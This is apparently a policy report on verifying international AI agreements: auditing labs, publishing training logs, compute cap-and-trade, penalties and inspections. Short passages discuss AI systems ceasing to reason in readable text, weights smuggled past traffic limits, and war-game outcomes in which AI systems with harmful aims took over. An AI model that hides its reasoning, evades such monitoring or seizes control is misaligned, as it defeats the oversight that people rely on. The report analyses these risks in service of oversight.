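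The plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second to protect the weights. Copying out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about twelve days at that rate. That is not long, but a thief would also have to outbid all other users for the whole channel during those days and disguise the model as something innocent in a public archive.

Even if companies published their logs, American and Chinese auditors would still work at the training sites to make sure that the logs were complete, since a company could otherwise publish only what it liked. But people other than the auditors could also work out what the logs meant.

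Customers may also get less privacy than Plan A promises. One critic pointed out that the plan limits services that keep no records to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, against 100 billion for services that keep full records. Those records would not be public, but a government could obtain them, and by then most business and political planning would go through AI. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share for services that keep no records. It also expects surveillance to be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. Scher similarly warns that a government could use parts of his own list for political repression.

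### Why Kokotajlo distrusts auditors

Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with independent auditors if governments refused to go further, but he expects them to miss things. If auditors visit once a month, staff know after each visit that they have weeks before the next, which is long enough for a large site to finish a forbidden training run.

Auditors based permanently on site have other problems. The rules may limit them to certain questions or parts of the site. There are only a few of them, and a company may talk them into accepting something they shouldn't. Kokotajlo imagines a company that trains a dangerously capable system and presents the work as harmless safety research. Only an expert in that field would see what was going on, and the auditors may not include one.

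Rival companies employ such experts and would profit from exposing a competitor. Academics and non-profit groups would have their own reasons to look. Kokotajlo compares the result to a court with a lawyer on each side, whereas an auditor today mostly hears from the company. Many independent readers will also probably catch a trick that each of them alone would probably miss, just as random checks of servers work better when there are more of them.

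His point about monthly visits counts against arrangements like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, but not against whole-lab inspection, because those inspectors would work on site alongside the staff. His other points apply to both.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced some of these difficulties during the months it spent on a report about the risk of losing control of AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. A METR staff member writes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to send questions in advance, each with an obvious link to the risk, and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security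 by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

Inspectors with access to a whole lab could look at the blueprints, but secrecy would still hamper them because they could not show an odd result to an outside specialist. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had missed. In another METR exercise, one employee spent three weeks testing a company's safeguards from the inside and could not tell his own manager how it was going.

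The METR writer would like total research transparency but doubts that it will happen, because it would destroy much of the value of secrets held by some of the world's most powerful companies and cause the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. The writer expects a more limited system of outside auditing and is most hopeful about evaluators who work inside the companies.

### Stolen secrets and dangerous methods

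Under whole-lab inspection, Chinese and American officials would read the code of each other's AI companies. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little, because the companies' secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs in company chat rooms. Governments can also bribe staff, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware.

Plan A's authors have made rough guesses about how much would leak, while noting that they are not security experts:

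| Arrangement | Share of new algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|
| Companies publish their research | 67 percent |
| Researchers and auditors work behind a security boundary, and redacted reports come out | 47 percent |
| Researchers and auditors may not leave or communicate | 14 percent |

Whole-lab inspection is closest to the middle row, though its inspectors would see more and might report what they saw to their governments. If the guesses are roughly right, keeping research behind a boundary that people cross every day protects only about a fifth more of it than publishing everything, which supports the AI Frontiers reply. But that reply covers only theft by states that already spy on AI companies. Publication would also give the methods to criminal groups, small laboratories and anyone with a few hidden chips, most of whom could not have stolen them.

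Plan A proposes the same solution as for hidden data centres, which is for regulators to hold back algorithmic research so that there are fewer dangerous methods to leak. Requiring companies to publish every discovery immediately would help regulators do this, because companies would have less reason to race for one. For example, many researchers now value being able to read the text in which AI systems reason, but each company has a motive to explore designs that give up this safeguard for better performance, in case a competitor does so first. A company would gain almost nothing from such a design if rivals could see and copy it immediately.

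If only inspectors saw a company's research, the company would keep its advantage over competitors, and so would have a motive to persuade the inspectors that a new design was safe. This is perhaps the strongest reason to publish the research, but a company that had to publish embarrassing results might avoid studying its models' misbehaviour.

Scher would instead have authorities review results from high-risk researchers before publication. He cites the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information on nuclear weapons design secret by default. The two positions follow from different treaties. A halt forbids the research, so any published advance is a leak, whereas Plan A lets the research continue, and outsiders can't judge its safety unless they see it. The drawback of publishing is that nobody can withdraw a method afterwards, so a regulator who wrongly allows one line of research can't undo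 the mistake.

### Sites that stay classified

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are unlikely to let in a rival's inspectors or publish their own training logs. A government could move a promising project from a company to a classified site, and the inspectors at the company might notice only that some staff had left.

AI Frontiers proposes looking for such sites by comparing chip sales with declared chips. If a country refuses inspection or withdraws from it, its rival could slow that country's work through export controls, cyberattacks or sabotage of its suppliers, without knowing exactly what the secret site was doing. This makes secrecy itself grounds for punishment. The rule is simple, but a country with a harmless classified data centre could clear itself only by opening it.

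International searches might solve this problem. Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets member states demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, which the inspected state cannot refuse. No state has ever used this power. Governments may be reluctant to demand inspections of a rival's secret sites because the rival could demand the same in return.

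Plan A would make the conflict worse, because although an army could presumably keep using finished models in private, it could not train its own leading model without publishing the work or breaking the deal.

### More than anyone can read

One megabyte a second is very little data for a data centre. If it were all plain text, at about 3,000 bytes a page, it would fill 29 million pages a day. Keeping up would take 120,000 full-time readers, each reading 240 pages a day. The database inside the site would be far larger. Whole-lab inspectors would face the same problem with every keystroke and message at a large company.

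AI systems would therefore have to do most of the reading under either design, and people would see what the systems picked out. This weakens the case for having many readers, because hundreds of people who rely on the same two or three AI models may all miss the same trick. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Rivals would study the leading company's logs closely, but a dull-looking experiment at a minor company might go unread.

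Plan A replies that a cheat could not predict which searches the public would run, whereas a company that deals with the same inspectors for years can learn what they tend to check. But inspectors can question researchers in person, which outsiders cannot. A combination would probably work better than either alone, with inspectors following up on what outsiders find.

Neither inspectors nor the public can read reasoning that AI systems don't write down. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of AI developers, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If models stop reasoning in readable text, people checking the logs will still see which experiments the models ran but may no longer be able to tell why.

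### Who decides what is unsafe?

People can agree on what an experiment was and still disagree about whether to allow it. In Plan A's example, a Chinese company finds in 2031 a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Companies and non-profits around the world notice it in the published logs. China's regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because tests before release would mean little if a model could pick up new abilities afterwards. The two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban.

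The critic of Plan A calls this half a deal. Agreements usually include a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization does for trade, so that the outcome doesn't depend entirely on who can apply more pressure. The critic doubts that governments would sign without one, and suspects that the United States and China would not accept the same procedure. The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. They think well-informed bargaining would still be significantly better than the present situation. They may be right, but their reply doesn't address the critic's doubt that governments would sign.

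Whole-lab inspection has the same gap. Its inspectors are only allowed to read, and AI Frontiers leaves the two governments to decide what to forbid. The SAFE AI Act draft is clearer, because it would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This works only where one government has authority over everyone involved.

Publication might make the rules easier to write. The METR writer argues that regulators would not have to foresee every loophole, because informed outsiders could publicly criticise a company that broke the spirit of a rule. Such criticism can embarrass a company that depends on customers and investors, but it would have less effect on one acting on its government's orders.

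### What owners have to disclose today

Current law requires data centres to report mainly on electricity and water. Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures such as energy use, water use, floor area and waste heat every year. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The threshold corresponds to roughly 500 H100s, so the register should include many buildings too small for satellites to pick out. However, the directive exempts sites used only for defence and civil protection, and operators do not have to report what their computers are working on.

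The EU's AI Act regulates models rather than data centres. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained each model and how much compute they used, and show this to regulators on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply to models on the European market, so regulators learn little about experiments that never lead to a product.

The United States had no federal AI law when Reuters reported on Anthropic's draft in October. California makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July that would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

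The closest thing the United States has to inspection is an accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed with President Trump in September. AP reports that it is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The White House's SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Neither these auditors nor any of the laws would give a foreign government access to a company's code or let the public see its training logs.

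## How would cap-and-trade for compute be run and policed?

Once monitors can measure how much computing a company does, a government can ration it. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total compute and divides it into permits that companies can buy and sell. Giving every company the same limit would be simpler but wasteful, because some would have compute to spare while others turned customers away. The United States began using cap-and-trade for sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1995, and the European Union for carbon dioxide in 2005. Nobody has tried it with compute, but there are three recent proposals to do so, each for a different purpose.

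### A year in the market

A compute market would probably copy the yearly cycle of the EU's carbon market. A regulator sets the cap, for example 10^26 FLOP, divides it into 100 permits for 10^24 FLOP each, and gives them away or auctions them. Each company meters its own use under a plan the regulator has approved, and an independent verifier checks its annual report. The company then surrenders one permit for every 10^24 FLOP it used, and the regulator cancels them. A company that surrenders too few pays a penalty. Verified carbon reports are due by 31 March and permits by 30 September, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, so a company with too few permits has six months to buy more.

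Suppose two firms share the cap, and without it each would use 75 units of 10^24 FLOP each. The regulator gives each firm 50 permits. Firm A can make its software more efficient for $400,000 per unit saved, up to 40 units. Firm B is already efficient, so to cut its use it would have to turn customers away, losing $1.6 million per unit. Permits trade at $1 million each.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
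|---|---|---|---|
| Use without a cap | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Permits received | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Permits traded | Sells 15 | Buys 15 | 0 |
| Use after trading | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Firm A cuts 40 units instead of the required 25 and sells the 15 permits it no longer needs. It earns $15 million from the sale, and the extra cuts cost it $6 million. Firm B pays $15 million to keep business worth $24 million. Each firm is $9 million better off than without trading. Total use stays at 100 units because Firm A can't surrender a permit it has sold.

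Firm A still does all its old work, on less than half the compute. Such savings would be pure gain in a carbon market, but here they also weaken any limit on what AI can do, and a permit price gives every company a reason to find more of them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its level each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep abilities level.

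### Permits for efficiency

In 2026 two researchers proposed a market that would make AI use less electricity and give smaller companies something to sell. It would cover only inference, because they think a cap on training would be too harsh on research. The government would give companies free permits, measured in power, according to a formula:

A = O × B × C

A is the company's allowance and O is its output in FLOP, perhaps averaged over two years. B is a benchmark for the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that runs on hydropower or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. Dividing the allowance by E, the power the company itself needs per FLOP, gives the computing it may do:

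FLOP allowed = O × C × B / E

With C at 1, a company that needs 25 percent more power per FLOP than the benchmark is allowed to do 80 percent of its usual work. A company that needs 20 percent less power can do 125 percent, or sell its leftover permits.

The researchers also calculate how much compute a company would choose to use. They assume that a model's errors shrink in proportion to 1/x^k as compute x grows, and that each unit of compute costs a to run. The best choice is then:

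without permits: x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

with permits at price b: x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k and a are both 1 and a permit costs 3, the company halves its use. The allowance doesn't appear in the second formula, so a company with spare permits cuts back as much as one with too few. The company with spare permits cuts back because it can sell every permit it doesn't use.

The proof holds only if permits have a price. If the regulator issues more permits than companies want, the price b falls to zero and the two formulas give the same answer. The researchers also expect total FLOP to fall as the benchmark improves, but this doesn't follow from their allocation formula. If the benchmark and every company became twice as efficient, B/E would stay the same and so would the FLOP allowed, though power use would halve. A company that grows also receives more permits later, so the regulator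 would have to scale the allowances down to keep the total fixed.

Because training is exempt, a company short of permits would gain by logging its customers' requests as training. Traffic limits, which catch training disguised as inference, would not catch inference disguised as training.

### Permits for safety

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes requiring permits only for high-stakes training runs, which a regulator would identify by their compute and by signs of what the model can do. The number of permits a run needs would depend on its risk. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier, which would be lower for developers with stronger safeguards, so that spending on safety would save a developer money on permits.

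At 10^24 FLOP per permit, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 50 permits with a multiplier of 0.5 and 200 with a multiplier of 2. Capping the number of permits therefore no longer fixes the total FLOP. A cap of 100 would allow 2 × 10^26 FLOP if every developer had the low multiplier, but only 5 × 10^25 if all had the high one.

The evaluators would come under heavy pressure because, if permits cost $1 million, the difference between those two multipliers is worth $150 million on a single run, far more than an evaluator's fee. They would also have to choose a multiplier before the model is trained, so they could examine the developer's safeguards and earlier models but not the new model itself. Christoph compares his scheme to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and acknowledges that those rules involve the same trade-offs between measurability and gaming.

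### Permits for economic stability

Plan A relies on its capability ceiling for safety, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that cap-and-trade is not one of its core principles. Governments in the scenario adopt cap-and-trade because they fear disruption from rapid economic growth. They let the production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year, which Kokotajlo says limits economic growth to about one doubling a year. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The cap on robots also makes it harder to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal collapses.

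Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds for a citizens' dividend, according to Buteau's summary. If the United States sold all 80 million robot permits in one year at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion. Divided among about 340 million people, that is about $47,000 each, close to the $45,000 dividend in the scenario. A few years later in the scenario, 8 percent of Americans are in paid work, so most voters would depend on the dividend. They might press the government to sell more permits, although a larger supply would also lower the price.

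| Proposal | What needs a permit | What the cap is for | How companies get permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference market | Power used for inference | Efficiency | Free, by formula |
| Christoph | High-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | Safety | Auction |
| Plan A | Robots and chips | Economic stability | Auction |

The same cap could not serve all these purposes. A government that wants efficiency can let total FLOP rise as long as each FLOP takes less electricity. One that wants to limit what AI can do has to tighten the cap as algorithms improve. Plan A's growth cap, by contrast, loosens fourfold every year. The monitoring would also differ, since Plan A's permits require monitors to count machines, while the other two proposals require them to measure use and to tell training from inference.

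### What the pollution markets have shown

In the American sulphur market, power stations had to fit their chimneys with instruments that measured emissions continuously, and send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency. When an instrument failed, the rules required a deliberately high estimate for the missing data, so a plant had nothing to gain from a broken meter. Nearly every plant surrendered enough permits each year to cover its emissions.

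A compute regulator could borrow the rule about gaps and charge a company for a week at full speed if it can't show what its chips were doing that week. This would settle many of the arguments over utilisation that make compute accounting difficult. At the example price, the difference between 40 and 45 percent utilisation at a site with 10,000 H100s is worth $1.3 million a month, so a company that can document the lower figure would have good reason to keep the records.

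*Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that cloud providers can already work out a job's type and the compute it used, mostly from information they have anyway. A provider that rents out chips has no obvious reason to understate a customer's use, because it bills for that use. But the largest AI developers also run their own data centres, where the same company would measure the compute and pay for the permits. Verifiers would need evidence the company can't edit, such as records from network taps.

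The EU relies more on paperwork. A European Commission guide (2022) lists four parties: the operator of the plant, the authority that approves its monitoring plan, the verifier who checks its report, and a national body that accredits verifiers. The operator hires the verifier, but a verifier who signs false reports can lose accreditation and, with it, the right to work. Compliance is high even among newcomers. Agence Europe reports that shipping companies, which joined the market in 2024, surrendered more than 99 percent of the permits they owed by the deadline.

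That figure shows that companies hand over permits for the emissions they report, but not how many of those reports are false. A compute market could have equally good figures while a company ran an undeclared data centre, because a registry has no record of chips that nobody has reported.

The worst frauds in the EU's carbon market involved permit trading rather than emissions reporting. Criminals bought permits from other member states free of value-added tax, sold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared without paying it to the government. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the loss at about €5 billion in 2009. In January 2011 the European Commission suspended spot trading after thieves broke into national registries and moved permits out of companies' accounts. These frauds didn't raise the cap, but they show that a registry's operators need to keep it secure and know who is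 behind each account. A buyer of smuggled chips could acquire permits through a front company like those used in the tax fraud.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

A company that is short of one permit can buy it at price p, or use the compute anyway and hope that nobody notices. If the chance of being caught is d and the penalty is F, cheating costs it d × F on average. Complying is cheaper when:

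d × F > p, or F > p / d

If a permit costs $1 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty for each missing permit has to exceed $5 million to deter cheating. If the chance of detection falls to 1 percent, the penalty has to exceed $100 million.

In the EU's carbon market, a company that fails to surrender a permit pays €100 per tonne and still owes the permit, according to DNV's *What are the requirements for EU ETS compliance?*. If a company caught cheating on a compute cap also had to buy the missing permit, the condition would become d × (F + p) > p. In the example, where the permit costs $1 million, a fine of just over $4 million would then be enough.

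The European fine works, though it looks too small by this test, because it punishes a shortfall that is practically certain to be detected. Once a company has reported its emissions, software compares the report with the permits surrendered. If a permit costs €75, a company caught without one pays €175 in all, so cheating would pay only if the chance of detection were below 43 percent. Hiding emissions from the report is a separate offence that is harder to detect, so its penalty has to be higher. The American sulphur law was stricter, with a fine of $2,000 a ton, more than ten times the usual permit price in the 1990s.

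Compute regulators would also need to distinguish honest shortfalls from false reports. A modest fine can deal with a company that reports its use honestly but holds too few allowances to cover it. The detection rate for false reports depends on the number of investigators. If they re-check 40 percent of reports and spot half the false ones they examine, they catch 20 percent of false reports. With half as many investigators, the rate would fall to 10 percent, and the fine would have to double to keep the expected penalty the same.

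A fixed fine can also stop working when permit prices change. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, reports that carbon prices fell 29 percent over three months in early 2026. Such a fall makes a fixed fine more effective, but if the price of a compute permit doubled to $2 million, the $5 million fine in the example would no longer deter anyone. Setting the fine as a multiple of the permit price would avoid this.

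The permit price also gives companies a new reason to hide chips. One H100 at 40 percent utilisation does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, which would require $13,000 of permits. Hiding the chip for three years would save about $39,000, more than the roughly $31,000 it cost in 2025.

Regulators can restrict trading as well as impose fines. Denmark's registry automatically blocks most transactions from the account of any company whose verified report is late, according to the Danish Business Authority's *Compliance*. A shipping company that fails to comply for two or more years running may have its ships banned from trading in the EU. A compute regulator could similarly stop a company from buying permits or new chips. Christoph would combine random audits with escalating penalties, aiming to make compliance cheaper than evasion rather than to police every run as it happens.

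### When one run matters more than the total

Christoph's approach suits offences that do limited harm. A tonne of carbon does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a regulator can tolerate a few cheats as long as total emissions fall. Compute is different because 10^27 FLOP spread over a million small jobs is routine, but the same amount used in one training run could produce the kind of model that even the least strict draft treaties ban.

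Such a run would take very little of the total in Plan A's figures. At 40 percent utilisation, 5 billion H100-equivalents do 2 × 10^24 FLOP every second, so they could complete 10^27 FLOP in a little over eight minutes, or 0.0016 percent of a year. Measuring the country's annual use to within 1 percent would be very accurate by the standards of a pollution market, but an error of that size could hide about 600 such runs.

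The deterrence condition fails here too. A company that secretly trains a forbidden model gains much more than the price of the permits it didn't buy. If it expects the model to be worth $10 billion and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion. Few companies could pay that, and raising the fine further wouldn't deter a company that already expects to go bankrupt if caught. A fine also can't undo the damage if the model is as dangerous as the treaty's drafters fear.

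A permit market therefore needs a separate limit on the compute used in a single run, which nobody can buy permits to exceed. Four of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare have such a limit, and none sells permits to exceed it. Permits could then divide up the compute below the limit. Christoph himself says that compute is not the same as harm and that permits would be only one layer of regulation.

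Kokotajlo's group has tested a cap without the other layers in war games where people play governments and AI companies. In one version of Plan A, the governments restricted how much compute went into AI development but couldn't see what companies did with it. They kept tightening the limit because they had no other information to act on, so researchers made little progress on safety. After a few years a new American administration lifted the restrictions, companies sped up development, and AI systems with harmful aims took over. Something like this happened about twice in roughly a hundred games. The players made up these stories, so they aren't evidence of what governments would do, but they illustrate how years can pass under a cap without anyone becoming safer.

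### Hoarding

Companies in the EU can save permits for later years. In 2025 they held a surplus of about 1.02 billion permits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. When the surplus is large, the EU uses a reserve to take permits off the market. The proposed inference market would also allow saving, which does little harm when permits cover only customers' requests.

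Saved training permits would be much more dangerous. A company allowed 10^26 FLOP a year could wait five years and put 5 × 10^26 into one run. Better algorithms would also let each saved permit achieve more. At Ho and colleagues' rate, each FLOP would achieve as much after five years as 243 FLOP do today. Training permits should therefore expire at the end of the year, even though companies would then rush to use what they had left.

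A rich company might also buy permits just to keep them from its competitors. Carbon permits are hard to corner because thousands of power stations and factories hold them, but a market for the largest training runs might have only a dozen serious buyers, so the regulator would have to cap each company's holdings. It would also have to find out who was behind every account, because banks and investment firms could hold permits for a company that had reached its cap. These firms did about 62 percent of the trading in European carbon permits in 2025, and ESMA found that they help companies buy permits and manage price risk, which they could also do in a compute market.

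### Moving abroad

A company can avoid the cost of permits by computing in a country that doesn't require them. The inference market proposal calls this AI leakage, after the carbon leakage that happens when factories move to escape climate rules, and would give permits away to discourage it. Free permits make it cheaper to stay, but selling permits would raise revenue, which Christoph would spend on training auditors in poorer countries and Plan A would pay to citizens.

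Free permits would not stop a company from selling its allowance and moving its work abroad anyway. A steelmaker has to build a new plant to do this, but an AI company can rent foreign chips over the internet. Another remedy could be modelled on the EU's shipping rules, which count half the emissions from voyages to or from countries outside its carbon market. A regulator could demand permits for the foreign compute behind any AI service sold in its territory. Verifiers would then need records from the foreign data centre, and the host government might refuse to let them in.

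Controlling new chips is the better protection, because developers will have few places to move to if the countries that make the chips sell only to members of the agreement. This would work less well against chips already installed in non-member countries, and it depends on China and the United States both staying in the agreement.

### Dividing the cap between countries

Before companies can receive permits, governments have to agree how much of the total each country gets. Dividing it by existing holdings would favour the United States for chips and China for robots. Dividing it by population would give China about four times as much of both as the United States. A sympathetic reviewer of Plan A expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no natural compromise. Negotiators would also have to define a robot and decide, for instance, whether a self-driving lorry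 is one. The reviewer would leave robots out of the first agreement and return to them a year or two later.

In the scenario, the United States keeps its lead in compute and in return lets China see its algorithms. Kokotajlo has no strong opinion on the exact terms and expects the two governments to trade concessions until both can accept the result. This seems realistic for a first agreement. But because the cap grows every year, the governments would have to settle the terms again each year, and Plan A has no procedure for resolving disputes.

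Other countries would want a share as well. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says they would receive some compute as a condition of joining Plan A. The plan projects that this will help produce about ten AI companies by 2035 that each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute, spread over three to six countries. Free trade in permits could undo that. Compute will flow to the leading company if it can outbid everyone else, and the balance between the two powers will shift if permits can be traded across borders. Plan A's governments would probably have to restrict trading to companies in the same country and limit how much each company could hold.

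The American share would then cause arguments at home. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that courts decide property claims. A company that had bought 100,000 chips and received permits for 60,000 might well sue. Carbon regulators have often answered similar complaints by handing out generous free permits at the start. Christoph notes that the EU issued too many permits early on and that their price crashed. The market recovered after regulators tightened the cap, and emissions in the sectors it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. But if a safety cap started out too loose, companies could finish training dangerous models before anyone tightened it.

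### Phones and laptops

None of these markets would initially cover consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could recruit that many in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and those machines used specialised AI chips.

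This could change if AI makes manufacturing much cheaper. The plan suggests acting if consumer hardware production seems likely to reach about twice its current level, which the Astral Codex Ten post predicts for the mid-2030s even without an economic boom. Governments could then issue permits for ordinary consumer chips, require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or exempt redesigned chips and limit the rest. Buyers would pay more but would not need a licence.

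It would make sense for manufacturers to hold these permits, because registrars would deal with a few chip makers instead of billions of owners, and verifiers could check factory output. Verifiers would also have to test whether the redesign worked, because a hidden way to restore the training functions would turn every exempt phone into unlicensed compute.

### Registrars, verifiers and investigators

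Registrars record who owns each permit, cancel those that companies surrender, and block companies' accounts when reports are late. Software already does most of this in the carbon market. Deciding who may open an account is harder, because the company named on the form may be a front for someone else. Under Plan A, buyers of AI chips would have to register with the government and get permission to resell them. Registrars could compare those records with the permit accounts and ask why a company with 10,000 chips had bought permits for only 2,000.

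Verifiers audit the companies' figures. They check that the meters cover every cable and chip, recalculate the FLOP from the job records, and visit sites to see whether the chips match the inventory. In an inference market they also have to test whether work logged as training was training. Christoph's scheme needs evaluators with different skills, who can judge a developer's safeguards and defend a multiplier that costs the company $100 million. An accreditation body has to check both verifiers and evaluators, ideally by repeating some of their work without warning.

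Investigators take over when the figures are inconsistent. They choose companies for random audits, follow up tips from employees, and look for suspicious trades, such as a company selling permits while its electricity use is rising. They have to find out whether a shortfall came from a faulty meter, a careless engineer or a hidden training run, because each carries a different penalty. Their findings have to stand up in court against the excellent lawyers of a company facing a fine of several billion dollars. If a government cheats, a fine from its own regulator only moves money between public accounts.

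## What happens when a monitor finds a breach?

A regulator can fine a company that breaks a permit rule, and courts can enforce the fine, but no court can enforce a penalty against the United States or China. Evidence of a breach is also likely to be less clear than a missing permit, because many suspected breaches begin with a reading that looks slightly wrong.

### From an odd reading to a finding

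Suppose the power meter at a declared site with 10,000 H100s shows half a megawatt more than the logged jobs should need. Software can raise the alert. An analyst at the monitoring body then decides whether to ask the owner about it, perhaps after checking whether the day was unusually hot. If the owner says a cooling pump is failing, the analyst can ask for the pump's repair record or re-run some of the logged jobs, and close the case if the findings match the owner's explanation.

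If the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, a senior official has to decide whether to send inspectors at short notice. They might find a faulty pump, or 500 chips on a cable that bypasses the network tap. The inspectors can establish that the chips are there, but someone with more authority has to decide whether the owner meant to cheat and what should follow.

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the governing council would decide whether a breach had occurred. The United States and China would each have a veto there, so either could block a finding against itself unless the rules barred it from voting on its own case. If one did block a finding, the other government would have to act alone.

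Plan A has no joint body to determine whether a breach occurred, so each government would draw its own conclusions from the published logs. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate bans on the most dangerous lines of research, and that anyone could check the evidence behind each ban.

### Twenty false alarms for every real one

Most alarms will be false even if the monitoring is good. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites and one of them is cheating. The monitoring catches 95 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest sites. On average, the results are:

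| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating sites | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Honest sites | 19.98 | 979.02 | 999 |
| All sites | 20.93 | 979.07 | 1,000 |

The result is about 21 alarms, one of them real. Any particular alarm has a less than 5 percent chance of being real (0.95 / 20.93), and catching every cheat would hardly change this. For half of all alarms to be real, monitors would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

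Monitors can also test the flagged sites again. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, there is a 69 percent chance that a site that fails both is cheating. After a third failure, the chance is 99 percent. But each test gives the real cheat another chance to pass, and there is a 14 percent chance that it passes at least one of the three.

The tests have to be of different kinds. If an inefficient cooling system makes an honest site look suspicious on one power meter, a second meter will give the same misleading result. Counting the chips or re-running the logged work would be more useful.

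The chance that an alarm is real also depends on what is already known about the site. If an informant has already named a site, and analysts think there is a one-in-ten chance that the informant is right, an alarm there has an 84 percent chance of being real. Someone has to estimate that one-in-ten chance by judging how far to believe the informant, because no instrument can measure it.

People also have to decide how much suspicion justifies each response. A 5 percent chance of cheating is enough to ask an owner for an explanation, but far too low to justify sanctions on a country. Monitors who ran this check every month would get about 240 false alarms a year, and an analyst who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 20 times out of 21.

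### The inspection that nobody has requested

Challenge inspections, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand of one another at short notice, are a strong way to settle such suspicions. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry it out. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state has requested one since the convention came into force in 1997. The OPCW has investigated in Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere, but under other procedures.

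The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as its director-general (2025) reminded member states. A government has to request one, and requesting a challenge inspection means publicly accusing another state. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target.

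Practical delays could also undermine surprise inspections. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 member states had not told it where its inspectors should enter the country, and 20 had not given it usable information about visas. A week's delay would matter even more under a compute cap, because 10,000 H100s could finish two training runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes inspections that can start without one state accusing another. The paper, published by Uppsala University, draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties and argues that states do not request challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. Under its proposed AI treaty, a monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and a large enough anomaly would automatically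 trigger an inspection. Governments could also request inspections.

This would make it easier to inspect a powerful country's sites, because nobody would have to accuse it and routine inspections would embarrass honest owners less. But if every alarm in the example led to a visit, inspectors would search 20 honest sites for each cheat and might learn commercial or military secrets at all of them. It would be better to trigger a second, remote test automatically and send inspectors only to sites that failed both. On the example's figures, that would mean 1.3 visits on average instead of 21.

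A cheat can also avoid setting off any fixed trigger by staying below it. A rival might tamper with a sensor to force an inspection of someone else's site, and a secret data centre with its own generator might not show up in the network's data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work. Setting them will be a political decision as much as a technical one, because negotiators will know roughly whose sites each threshold would expose.

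Automatic triggers seem worth having for declared sites despite these problems, but they would not settle what to do if guards turned inspectors away. Governments would then have to decide whether to treat the refusal as a breach, and would again accuse one another.

### What the European Union can do to a company

Rules for companies are further along. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission has exclusive authority over these models and delegates it to its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The same institution therefore investigates a company, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the penalty.

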